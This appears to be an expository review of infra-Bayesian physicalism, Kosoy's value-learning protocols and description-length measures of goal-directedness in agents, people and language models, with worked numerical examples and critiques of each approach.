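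Suppose a donor pays for mosquito nets in a distant district and will never learn what happened to them. She thinks it equally likely that they prevent 100 cases of malaria and that they prevent none. U′ counts her donation as preventing 50 cases, which is wrong either way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that a theory of learning should show how well an agent does in the universe it inhabits, while results about U′ describe an average over universes. U′ also depends on what the agent can observe. The donor reads letters, while a machine might read pixels from a camera, so their functions apply to different kinds of history and we can't directly say that they have the same goal.

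A utility function U over the world itself needs a vocabulary, or ontology, for describing it. If U refers to solid objects and the agent later concludes that everything consists of quantum fields, U no longer applies to anything in the agent's best theory. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. The designer could give each physical theory a "bridge rule" that translates its terms into those of U.

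Kosoy and Appel object that bridge rules give absurd hypotheses short descriptions. Once a hypothesis contains a program for finding paperclips, it takes only a few more bits to add that a constant of physics doubles whenever all the paperclips are red. AIXI has the same problem with its observations. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy imagines a towel thrown over an AI's camera. "All pixels are black" is a very simple event in terms of pixels, so AIXI gives non-negligible weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when it happens. If the extra clause takes 20 bits, this hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Stating it in terms of particles would require a description of the camera, which might take 10,000 bits and would make the hypothesis's weight negligible.

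### Which programs the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 as an attempt to do without bridge rules. An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each plan by its worst expected result within the set. "Physicalism" here means that hypotheses describe the universe without giving the agent a special place in it.

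Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computation. The physical part, φ, is a whole history of the universe in whatever terms the hypothesis uses. The computational part, γ, lists an output for every program under consideration. The agent needs beliefs about γ because it doesn't know in advance what most programs will output.

If a computer runs a program that outputs 0 or 1 and displays the result on a bulb, the only possible combinations of output and bulb state are (1, lit) and (0, dark). If the bulb is unrelated to the program, all four combinations are possible.

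The bridge transform adds a third item, α, the set of lists γ that the physical history leaves open. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) defines the transform by two conditions, given here in simplified form. First, γ must belong to α. Second, if we replace γ with any other member of α and keep the physical history fixed, the original hypothesis must still allow the combination.

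Suppose the connected bulb is lit. If α were {0, 1}, we could replace the output 1 with 0 and get (0, lit), which the hypothesis excludes. So α must be {1}. The physical history determines the program's output, which in this framework means that the universe runs the program. With the unconnected bulb, the hypothesis allows (0, lit), so α can be {0, 1} and the universe need not be running the program.

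In an intermediate case, the bulb might light with probability 0.8 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. Both distributions give at least 0.3 to "lit" and at least 0.2 to "dark", so they overlap by 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is not running is then at most this overlap.

It is less clear that the answer is objective. If a hypothesis already includes a program's output, the bridge transform treats that output as physically settled, even if it is only something the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the universe, so whatever it learns leaves a physical record. They suggest that other agents might therefore have to agree about which programs are running, but they have no formal theory of this yet.

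### Locating an agent and stating its goal

An agent in this framework is a program, G, that takes a history and returns an action. Kosoy explains to Filan that one can find out whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room by comparing two cases. In one, G responds to a red room by raising its left hand, and in the other by raising its right. If the physical universe would look different in the two cases, the universe is running G with a red room as input, so the agent will see one. This method doesn't need a bridge rule to specify where in the universe the agent's eyes are.

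The utility function then depends on γ and α, that is, on which programs are running and what they output. (Kosoy and Appel use loss functions, which only reverses the sign.) A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which the universe runs G. A paperclip maximiser starts from some model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition, and wants the universe to run computations of that model that contain many paperclips. The model doesn't have to be the final theory of physics, which is how the framework is meant to avoid ontological crises. The framework also gives all agents' goals the same domain, so *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* can define two agents as having the same goal if their utility functions are equal.

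A drawback of the framework is that it requires accepting computationalism, the view that a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing. Filan asks whether an agent could distinguish a quantum universe that simulates a classical one from a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy answers that it more or less couldn't, because it cares which computations run and not what they run on. The agent also doesn't care how many copies of a computation run. Kosoy points out that nobody can say, for instance, whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is running one copy or two. Many people would say that they want their friends to exist in the real world and not just in a simulation, but the framework cannot express that preference.

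Physicalism also doesn't shorten the description of human values. A utility function that rewards diamonds has to include enough physics to define a diamond, and Kosoy and Appel expect a human's utility function to rely on a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. That theory could be extremely long. They also don't yet have a method for handling goals defined in terms of a physical theory that involves chance.

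### From PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's alignment protocol uses the bridge transform to find the programs that the universe runs, and a measure of agency to identify which of them are agents and what they want. A machine could then adopt the goals of the right agent.

She called the 2022 version PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the machine from existing. Formally, the agent has some policy under which the machine's program would never have run. For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine would find its precursors and decide which were human, then pursue some combination of the humans' utility functions. It would discard any hypothesis with a hostile precursor, because such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation built to mislead it.

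Kosoy herself noticed a gap in this definition. If a hypothesis already implies that an engineer builds the machine, then "the engineer doesn't build it" contradicts the hypothesis, and the test gives no usable answer. She suggested also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that don't specify whether the engineer builds the machine. She had no concrete plan for distinguishing humans from other precursors.

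*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the later version, Physicalist Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but significantly better. This version has a single user and identifies that person by cause and effect. The machine starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it displays while it watches the user through a camera. No other agent should have such a short, tight causal loop with the machine early in its history. For each hypothesis in its prior, the machine would:

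1. find all the agents;
2. pick out the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one;
3. infer the user's utility function.

The machine would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, evaluating outcomes under each hypothesis with the user's utility function in that hypothesis. This function depends only on the user's past, so the machine gains nothing by making the user easier to please.

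The room must not contain another agent that the measure might wrongly identify as the user. Kosoy compares this danger to *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist shares a teleportation machine with an insect.

A simulation could still mislead a machine about which universe it is in, and the machine would then serve the wrong user. In response, Kosoy informally conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. A simulation good enough to fool the machine would have to include the user in detail, so the user should find the simulation hypothesis about as plausible as the machine does. This argument only works if people count as physicalist agents, and Kosoy is unsure whether they do.

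### How the protocol scores a utility function

To infer what an agent wants, PreDCA gives each candidate utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr over π ~ ξ of [ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ].

Here ⌈G⌉ is the agent's source code, G* is the policy it actually follows, and ξ is a simplicity prior over policies. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the expected utility if the agent with that source code followed policy π. The denominator is the probability that a policy drawn at random from ξ would do at least as well as G*, as measured by U. The numerator is the usual simplicity weight.

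Kosoy and Appel define physicalist intelligence as minus the logarithm of the denominator. The logarithm of the weight is therefore the agent's physicalist intelligence at pursuing U, minus K(U), up to a constant. Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence includes a similar subtraction.

Suppose a machine is trying to work out what a gardener wants. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate for U | K(U) in bits | Chance that a random policy does as well | Logarithm of the weight |
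|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomatoes | 200 | 2^(−900) | 700 |
| Ripe tomatoes for little work | 260 | 2^(−1000) | 740 |
| Exactly what the gardener does | about 1,500 | about 2^(−1500) | about 0 |
| Nothing matters | 5 | 1 | −5 |

Adding "for little work" makes the goal's description 60 bits longer, but the gardener is so efficient that matching her on both tomatoes and work is 100 bits harder than matching her on tomatoes alone. The net difference of 40 bits makes the longer goal about a trillion times as probable as the shorter one. The trivial utility function again gains nothing.

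The denominator depends on what would have happened if the gardener had followed a different policy. This is awkward if someone elsewhere is simulating her with false memories, because changing her policy would also change the simulation. Kosoy and Appel hold an agent responsible for its action after a given history only if the universe also ran the agent on every earlier stage of that history. They describe this definition as tentative.

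Like goal-directed intelligence, the rule assumes that agents tend to succeed at their goals. It also requires a boundary between the gardener and her surroundings. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a person's outputs are muscle movements or signals from the brain, and whether the inner monologue counts. Kosoy suspects that a mature theory would treat some of a person's thinking as communication with an internal computer, so the policy would include thoughts as well as outward behaviour. This could help determine whether Alice, the poker player, calls to win money or to flatter Bob. If her policy includes whether she works out the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, the two explanations no longer fit it equally well. But the theory does not yet specify which events in a brain count as working out the odds.

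### The monotonicity problem

The unconnected bulb also shows why a physicalist agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. The bridge transform allows α to be {0, 1}, which means that the universe isn't running the program. But it also allows α to be {1}, because then α has no other member to swap in. The agent judges plans by their worst case, so if it wanted the program not to run, the worst case for every plan would be that the program runs.

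Kosoy and Appel therefore require utility functions to obey a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome, and it must welcome extra copies of itself, since only the best-off copy counts. An agent that cares about others can't prefer that a life of torture never happen. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that most people do have preferences of that kind.

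Their favoured explanation is that perfect physicalists would obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also expect the practical damage to be small. A machine that obeyed the principle would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they argue that something must already have gone badly wrong for it to face that choice. They admit that another case is more worrying. A machine serving two users might build a separate world for each, and one user's world could contain atrocities against copies of the other.

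If people are not physicalists, the protocol has to translate their goals into a form the machine can use. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that after such a translation the machine might ignore computations the user wants to prevent. Kosoy hopes this would matter little because the machine would have little reason to run them. She also sketches a machine that would reason from the user's point of view and so would not need the principle, but the idea is at a very early stage.

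Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. His "conservative" version starts with only the largest sets α, in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis permits. For the unconnected bulb, it keeps {0, 1} and drops {1}. The agent can now be certain that the program isn't running and can prefer that it not run. Ogren proves that this version always produces consistent beliefs about computation, and that applying it to such beliefs leaves them unchanged.

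Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and called it an easy way out, because it conflicts with learning about the world in finer detail. Suppose the agent discovers a chip behind the wall that runs the program. Under the original transform, its beliefs move from "perhaps running" to "running". Under the conservative one, they move from "not running" to "running", so the finer description contradicts the coarser one instead of adding to it. Kosoy and Appel expected this to impair the agent's learning. But people often revise their beliefs this way, and a framework in which an agent can't want to prevent torture seems to have the worse problem.

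### What has been proved

The theorems are mostly about the bridge transform. Kosoy and Appel prove that it always exists for finite sets of programs and physical states, and that a more informative hypothesis gives a more informative result. They also show that, under some assumptions, the physicalist calculation gives the same expected loss as the usual one for an agent with an ordinary boundary between itself and the world. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't simulate itself in situations that never occur.

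They do not prove that a physicalist agent learns well, and they leave open how to define a suitable simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses. There is also no obvious physicalist counterpart to AIXI, because the measure of physicalist intelligence requires the agent's source code, and an uncomputable agent like AIXI has none. The theory can therefore compare agents but doesn't yet define a perfect one.

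*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applied infra-Bayesian physicalism to physics in 2024, calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Physicalist Superimitation is less developed. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this protocol as informal, and no theorem shows that its scoring rule would recover a person's values. Ogren's 2025 post appears to be the latest substantial result on infra-Bayesian physicalism as of October 2026.

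### Preferences without complete worlds

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, questioned this starting point in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He accepts that rational preferences should be coherent but denies that coherence requires a computable utility function over complete descriptions of the world. An agent inside the world can't store a complete description of it, and people valued their children without knowing that atoms exist.

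Demski prefers the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events it can conceive of, such as "it rains tomorrow". The events need not be built up from complete worlds, since any event may divide into finer ones without end. Coherence requires the utility of an event to be the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by probability. For two events A and B that can't both happen,

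U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

If rain has probability 0.25 and utility 8, and dry weather has probability 0.75 and utility 4, then "rain or dry" has utility 5.

This allows preferences that no program could compute from a history. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 if a button is pressed at some point and 0 if it never is. This function is uncomputable because a press could always come later, just as the digit 2 could in the earlier example. The agent can still sensibly estimate how good the event "someone presses it eventually" is.

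Kosoy replied in the comments that U can be defined in whatever large-scale terms the agent's values use, without referring to microscopic physics. The agent can learn the physics later as a more detailed account of how the large-scale world behaves. It would also start with some knowledge of the microscopic details, which answers Demski's worry that it would be too frightened to run any unusual experiment. Kosoy considers utility functions like the one in the button example strange and poorly motivated, because an agent that has one may have no optimal policy. Demski was willing to settle for agents with bounded losses, because he didn't want to rule out preferences people might really have.

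Her reply answers the complaint about atoms well. Demski's better argument is that people have no single large-scale vocabulary. He imagines someone who thinks partly like a classical economist, who values only individual satisfaction, and partly like a hippie, who sees people as having good or bad energy. The two views hardly describe the same things, so they can't simply be averaged. Combining them takes philosophical work, which may never be complete.

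Kosoy answered that we should not expect a natural mathematical theory to reconcile economists with hippies. She would treat humans as only partly coherent agents whose preferences change, and have the machine learn how they change as a fact about people. This preserves the general theory of agents but concedes that it describes humans only partly. If a person's preferences change in ways that no principle of rationality dictates, the extraction rule must specify which version of the person to use. In Physicalist Superimitation, the designer makes this choice and reasonably picks the user's past self.

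Even coherent preferences over events don't determine a unique U in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. In the example above, rain could instead have a probability of 0.325 and a utility of about 6.15, and dry weather a probability of 0.675 and a utility of about 4.44. "Rain or dry" would still have a utility of 5, and the three events would keep their order. Bolker showed that this kind of change is always possible when utilities are bounded, so we can't fully separate what an agent wants from what it believes using its preferences alone. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes a related ambiguity in Kosoy's own setting and suggests recovering the product of belief and utility instead. In the weather example, that product is 2 for rain and 3 for dry weather with either set of numbers.

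Kosoy defends the idea of a human utility function by comparing it to the sun's centre of mass. Nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use its centre of mass without difficulty. They can do so because every sensible way of drawing the sun's edge puts the centre in nearly the same place. No one has shown that sensible ways of drawing the edge of a person, or of choosing a moment in that person's life, give nearly the same U.

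If Demski is right, the question of whether U has a short description also changes, because an uncomputable U has no finite K(U). A person's present judgements about the events they can conceive of have a finite description, and so does the process that revises those judgements. Either description might be short or long. The person would have a single utility function only if the revisions eventually converged, and a natural one only if they converged to the same result regardless of what the person read or heard first.

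## How well a utility function summarises real behaviour

An observer can test whether a goal is a good description of an agent without knowing whether the agent contains a utility function. The observer uses the goal to predict the agent's actions, then adds the number of bits needed to state the goal and the prediction method to the number needed to record the agent's actual actions, given the predictions. The goal is a good description if this total is smaller than the length of the shortest description of the same actions that mentions no goal.

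Suppose the café's customer chooses between coffee and tea on 1,000 mornings. A plain list of her choices takes 1,000 bits. An observer who expects coffee nine times in ten can record the same choices in about 469 bits. But he saves the same amount whether he says she wants coffee or has a habit of taking it, so the saving is not evidence of a goal.

### Utilities as code lengths

Suppose an agent chooses each option x with a probability proportional to exp(βU(x)). Then

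P(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Z, so U(x) = (ln P(x) + ln Z) / β,

where Z is the sum of exp(βU) over all the options. Utilities are therefore the logarithms of probabilities, up to a scale and a constant. The most efficient code for a series of choices gives option x a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so options with higher utility get shorter codewords. Fitting a utility function to a record of choices in this way amounts to looking for the code that makes the record shortest.

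If someone takes coffee half the time, tea a quarter of the time, and juice and water an eighth each, the best codewords have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which averages 1.75 bits per choice. A code that treats all four drinks alike uses 2 bits. With β = ln 2, the utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0 give exactly these probabilities.

*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010) derives the link between utility and probability from three axioms: utilities are real numbers, the utilities of successive events add, and utility rises with probability. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so utility must be a positive constant times the logarithm of probability, because no other increasing function turns products into sums.

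Any set of nonzero probabilities over one menu yields utilities in this way, so a good fit to a single menu is no evidence that U summarises the agent's behaviour. Testing the same U on other menus is informative. If the café runs out of tea, the utilities above predict coffee, juice and water in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. Predictions of this kind fail for a diner who switches from one wine to another when a third is added to the list.

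John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, applies the idea to states of the world instead of choices. His example is building a house. In a code that has short words for worlds with a house and long words for worlds with piles of timber, the builder's work shortens the description of the world. For any utility function u over finitely many states and any positive number α, one can define a probability distribution M₂ by

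P(x | M₂) = exp(αu(x)) / Z.

Maximising expected u then leads to the same choices as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in the best code for M₂.

For the heating controller, let u be 1 if the thermometer shows "right" and 0 otherwise, and let α be ln 8. M₂ gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" and "hot" 0.1 each, so "right" takes 0.32 bits and the others take 3.32 each. The sensible rule keeps the room right for two hours out of three, so it needs an average of 1.32 bits per hour. Turning the heating on and off in alternate hours keeps the room right half the time and needs an average of 1.82 bits per hour.

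The expected length is also the sum of the world's entropy (a measure of its unpredictability) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the world's actual distribution and M₂. Wentworth therefore describes a utility maximiser as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model. If the entropy is fixed, only the divergence is left to minimise.

A commenter asked how this could work for someone who always wants more paperclips, since there is always a better world but no description can be shorter than 0 bits. Wentworth replied that one can stop requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 and count only the difference in bits between states. Each extra paperclip then saves a fixed number of bits, and there is no shortest description.

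None of this makes U itself short. A program for either u or M₂ needs only a few more lines to compute the other, so the two have nearly the same description complexity. Another commenter gave an example of how much the length of a utility function can differ from the length of a state's description. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and somebody hates a quarter of them, picked at random, and likes all the others equally. Describing an arbitrary state takes 100 bits and describing a liked one takes 99.58, so satisfying this person completely saves less than half a bit. But the utility function is a random list that takes about 10³⁰ bits to write down.

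Fernando Rosas (2026), in *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, reaches utilities without assuming that the agent has a goal at all. He starts from Roy Fox's notion of a capability space, the set C of all probability distributions over the world's future that an agent could bring about by choosing one policy or another. If the agent can also choose between policies by lottery, C has no dents or holes. A standard operation, the Legendre–Fenchel transform, re-describes such a shape by the flat surfaces that touch it from outside. Here the result is

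h(u) = max over p in C of Σ p(x)u(x),

which is the highest expected utility the agent could achieve if its goal were u. Knowing h for every u is enough to reconstruct C.

Suppose a controller can make the probability that a room's reading is "right" anything from 0.2 to 0.7. If u rewards that reading, the best the controller can do is 0.7. If u rewards every other reading instead, the best it can do is 0.8, so the lowest probability of "right" is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The two results together give the whole range. Rosas suggests testing AI systems in a similar way, because measuring a system's best performance on a task rules out some of the things it might be able to do.

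Rosas notes that these utilities do not have their usual meaning. Each function u stands for a question about what the agent could achieve. The full set includes every random table of numbers as well as every sensible goal, and the transform does not pick out one function as the agent's own or favour functions with short descriptions.

### Agents and devices

To learn whether a system is better described with a goal or without one, an observer has to compare both descriptions on the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison using Bayes' rule. It defines a "device" as a rule that maps past inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output, and an "agent" as a utility function combined with a method of maximising it that sometimes makes mistakes. The observer gives each class a probability of one half, spreads that probability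 over the members of the class, and updates on the system's behaviour.

Examples from Dennett illustrate the idea. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire would not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, for the same reason that the heating controller's goal-directed intelligence is near 0. A goal can be the better summary even of a system that does no planning. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than the huge list of numbers that describes the network mechanically.

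The experiments use a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which the experimenter moves a triangle up, down, left or right. A device can respond only to the cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move, so there are 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and usually takes a shortest route. The table shows the results converted to bits, and fewer bits mean a better description.

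| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 93 | 44 if goals can change, 133 if not |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

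Listing the moves takes 2 bits per step, or 50 bits for the 25 steps in circles. Describing the circles by a goal takes more bits than listing the moves, while a device rule halves the length. For the random run, both descriptions are slightly longer than the 200-bit list. The slow route to the blue balloon still favours the agent explanation by odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple reaction to nearby cells would lead to it.

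The triangle that changed course looks like an agent only if the observer allows its goal to change. Orseau and colleagues added this option because Baker and colleagues had found in 2009 that people often switch goals partway through a task. Each switch takes extra bits to describe, which prevents the observer from explaining every step by a new goal.

The experiment does not test whether goals have short descriptions, because the researchers chose goals that do. Naming one of four balloons takes 2 bits, and the description length of the agent hypothesis leaves out its map of the grid and its route-planner. The device class also excludes rules that mention the triangle's position, some of which might have described the successful routes well.

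Orseau and colleagues also discuss a version that covers all computable devices and all computable goals. With the Solomonoff prior, they face the same problem that led Kosoy to penalise computation, and they also suggest a prior that penalises running time. But if devices are penalised for their computation and agents are not penalised for planning, almost everything looks like an agent. They propose compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This adjustment is reasonable, but the observer has to choose it. They accept that the answer depends on the observer and call the resulting probability subjective.

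### Scoring a policy against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the comparison of two classes with a continuous score. In its simplest example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, finds the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success at the stated goal. Each policy is a prediction of how an agent with that level of competence would pursue the goal. The score is the accuracy of the best prediction minus the accuracy of guessing at random.

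For the mouse, the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Recording each move then takes 0.72 bits instead of 1, so the score is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms the paper uses. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the maximum of 1 bit, and one that moves at random gets 0. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because the goal is just as useful for predicting its moves. The paper mentions that a minus sign could mark such cases.

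The experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which an agent must reach a goal along the top row without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. The researchers scored each policy against the reward function they had set and against the best utility function a neural network could find. The scores use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

| Policy | Score for the set reward | Score for the best utility found |
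|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| One action in ten is a random choice | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Four actions in ten are random choices | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| Nine actions in ten are random choices | 0.008 | 0.091 |

More policies succeed when the goal is wider, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit and the score falls, although it rises slightly at four squares. The neural network's score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. In the first row, the network scores lower than the true reward because its search can miss the best function.

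The utility function that best predicts behaviour may differ from the one the policy was built to maximise. The gap is largest for the policy that acts at random one time in ten, probably because the measure assumes that an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy acts at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The neural network can partly compensate for this wrong model of mistakes by changing the utility function.

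The score does not penalise U for being long. A function that assigns a separate number to each of the 40 squares would take about 400 bits at ten bits per number. If it saved 26.1 units, or about 38 bits, on each run, an observer would need 11 runs before the total saving exceeded the length of the function. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* excludes trivial utility functions by letting U depend only on chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and not on its actions. It mentions penalising complex functions as an alternative.

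The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic language model has the maximum score with respect to its own text, while an agent may appear aimless if the chosen variables leave out what it cares about. The measure also tends to identify an agent's means as goals, because if the agent can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. For example, a controller that affects people's comfort only through room temperature scores at least as high for temperature as for comfort.

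Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, but some of their examples support this less than they suggest. They imagine one mouse in a grid without cheese and another that a black hole will swallow whichever way it goes, and object that random and purposeful movement look the same. In both cases every policy has the same expected utility, so the formula gives 0. This result is sensible if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, because neither situation provides any.

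They have a better argument about how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player might want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. Penalising longer descriptions helps, because an extra clause is then justified only if it predicts enough additional behaviour to offset the penalty. Often, though, the record won't include matches in which these goals would lead to different behaviour, and the size of the penalty for a clause depends on the language the observer writes it in.

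Other agents cause a further difficulty. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system. An observer can still use the score, provided they fix the variables and the rival descriptions before looking at the behaviour.

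### People choosing between gambles

Economists and psychologists have made this comparison for people, mostly with gambles for money. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Of the respondents, 80% chose the certain amount. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

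If receiving nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires U(3,000) > 0.8 · U(4,000). The second requires 0.25 · U(3,000) < 0.2 · U(4,000), or U(3,000) < 0.8 · U(4,000), so no utility function for money can satisfy both. Random errors do not explain the pattern either, because someone who chooses with probability proportional to exp(βU) picks the gamble with the higher expected utility more often in both questions.

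In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility theory, people overweight some probabilities and underweight others, and measure gains and losses from a reference point. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues compared such theories on roughly ten thousand pairs of gambles, far more than in any earlier experiment. They fitted neural networks that were each constrained to follow a particular theory. Even with the best utility curve a network could find, expected utility theory predicted people's choices less well than prospect theory. With enough data, a model in which a gamble's value could depend on the gamble it was paired with did better still.

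Expected utility is therefore a useful first approximation to these choices, but a slightly longer description can summarise them better. Prospect theory's usual formulas add only a few numbers, which might take 50 bits to specify but would soon save more than that when describing thousands of choices.

The utility function in these experiments is a curve over amounts of money, which one or two numbers can describe. This is little evidence that a function that also ranks friendship, adventure and a fair society would be short. Even for a single everyday activity, a useful summary can be long. Google Maps' model of route preferences, for example, has 360 million parameters.

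### The preferences of language models

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they could ask any person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, answering only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

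They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that x beats y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the gap between the two means into a probability. This works much like the exp(βU) rule, except that some outcomes can have less certain utilities than others.

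The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger and more capable models. Those models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if every preference were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

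The results are good evidence that the choices are consistent, and consistency shortens their description. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, but the fitted utilities are only 1,000 numbers, or about 10,000 bits at ten bits each. However, a random ranking of the same outcomes would also have no cycles, and it would take about 3,800 bits to write down, with no shorter description available. Adding another 500 outcomes would more than double that length. The absence of cycles therefore shows that some table of utilities exists, but not whether a short rule generates it.

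Some of the other tests come closer to showing structure that would shorten the description of U. In one, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that lead with different probabilities to a good or a bad ending. Suppose the good ending has utility 10, the bad one has utility 0, and the starting situations lead to the good ending 70% and 20% of the time. A consistent planner should give the starting situations utilities of 7 and 2, so only two of the four utilities can be chosen independently. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Larger models' utilities for lotteries also came closer to the average utility of the possible results.

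For quantities of a good, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b,

which replaces a table of amounts with two numbers. It often fitted very well, and they left out goods for which it did not. From such curves they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

That calculation magnifies small errors. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a = 0.2, a gap of 0.46 in b gives a rate of 10, and a gap of 0.6 gives a rate of 20. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.14, which is small on that scale, could double the number of lives. When asked directly, the model's answer may also be that it doesn't prefer one country's people, and a utility function fitted to the forced choices leaves out that answer.

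The way the researchers combined answers also affects what counts as a preference. If a model always answers "A", averaging over the two orders gives each outcome 50%, so the method records the model as indifferent. If a model always picks x when x comes first and picks it 40% of the time when it comes second, the average is 70% for x. The fitted utilities would then describe a steady preference for x, although swapping the order changes the answer more often than not. The prompt also has no option for judging two outcomes equally good.

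Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and a smaller version kept the same utilities when they changed the language, spelling, wording or labels of the options, or put the question after a long passage of computer code. The correlations were high, which suggests that the averages are stable but does not show how often an individual answer depends on the order of the options. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural preferences language models express vary considerably with the format of the questions. Both results can hold because averaging removes much of the variation that would appear in a single format.

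Stated preferences may also fail to predict what a model does in other settings. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, and smaller models did so much less often.

An agent's choices about when to receive money can follow a regular pattern without coming from one stable utility function. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts later. Among models that answered consistently, a hyperbolic curve best fitted the choices of the larger ones, as it often does for people. Suppose such a curve divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1n after n months. The agent then prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which is worth about $940. If both payments move two years into the future, they are worth about $290 and $375,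 so the agent prefers the larger one. It would therefore plan to wait for the $1,500, then change its mind once the $1,000 was available immediately. One number is enough to describe this curve, even though the choices it produces are inconsistent over time.

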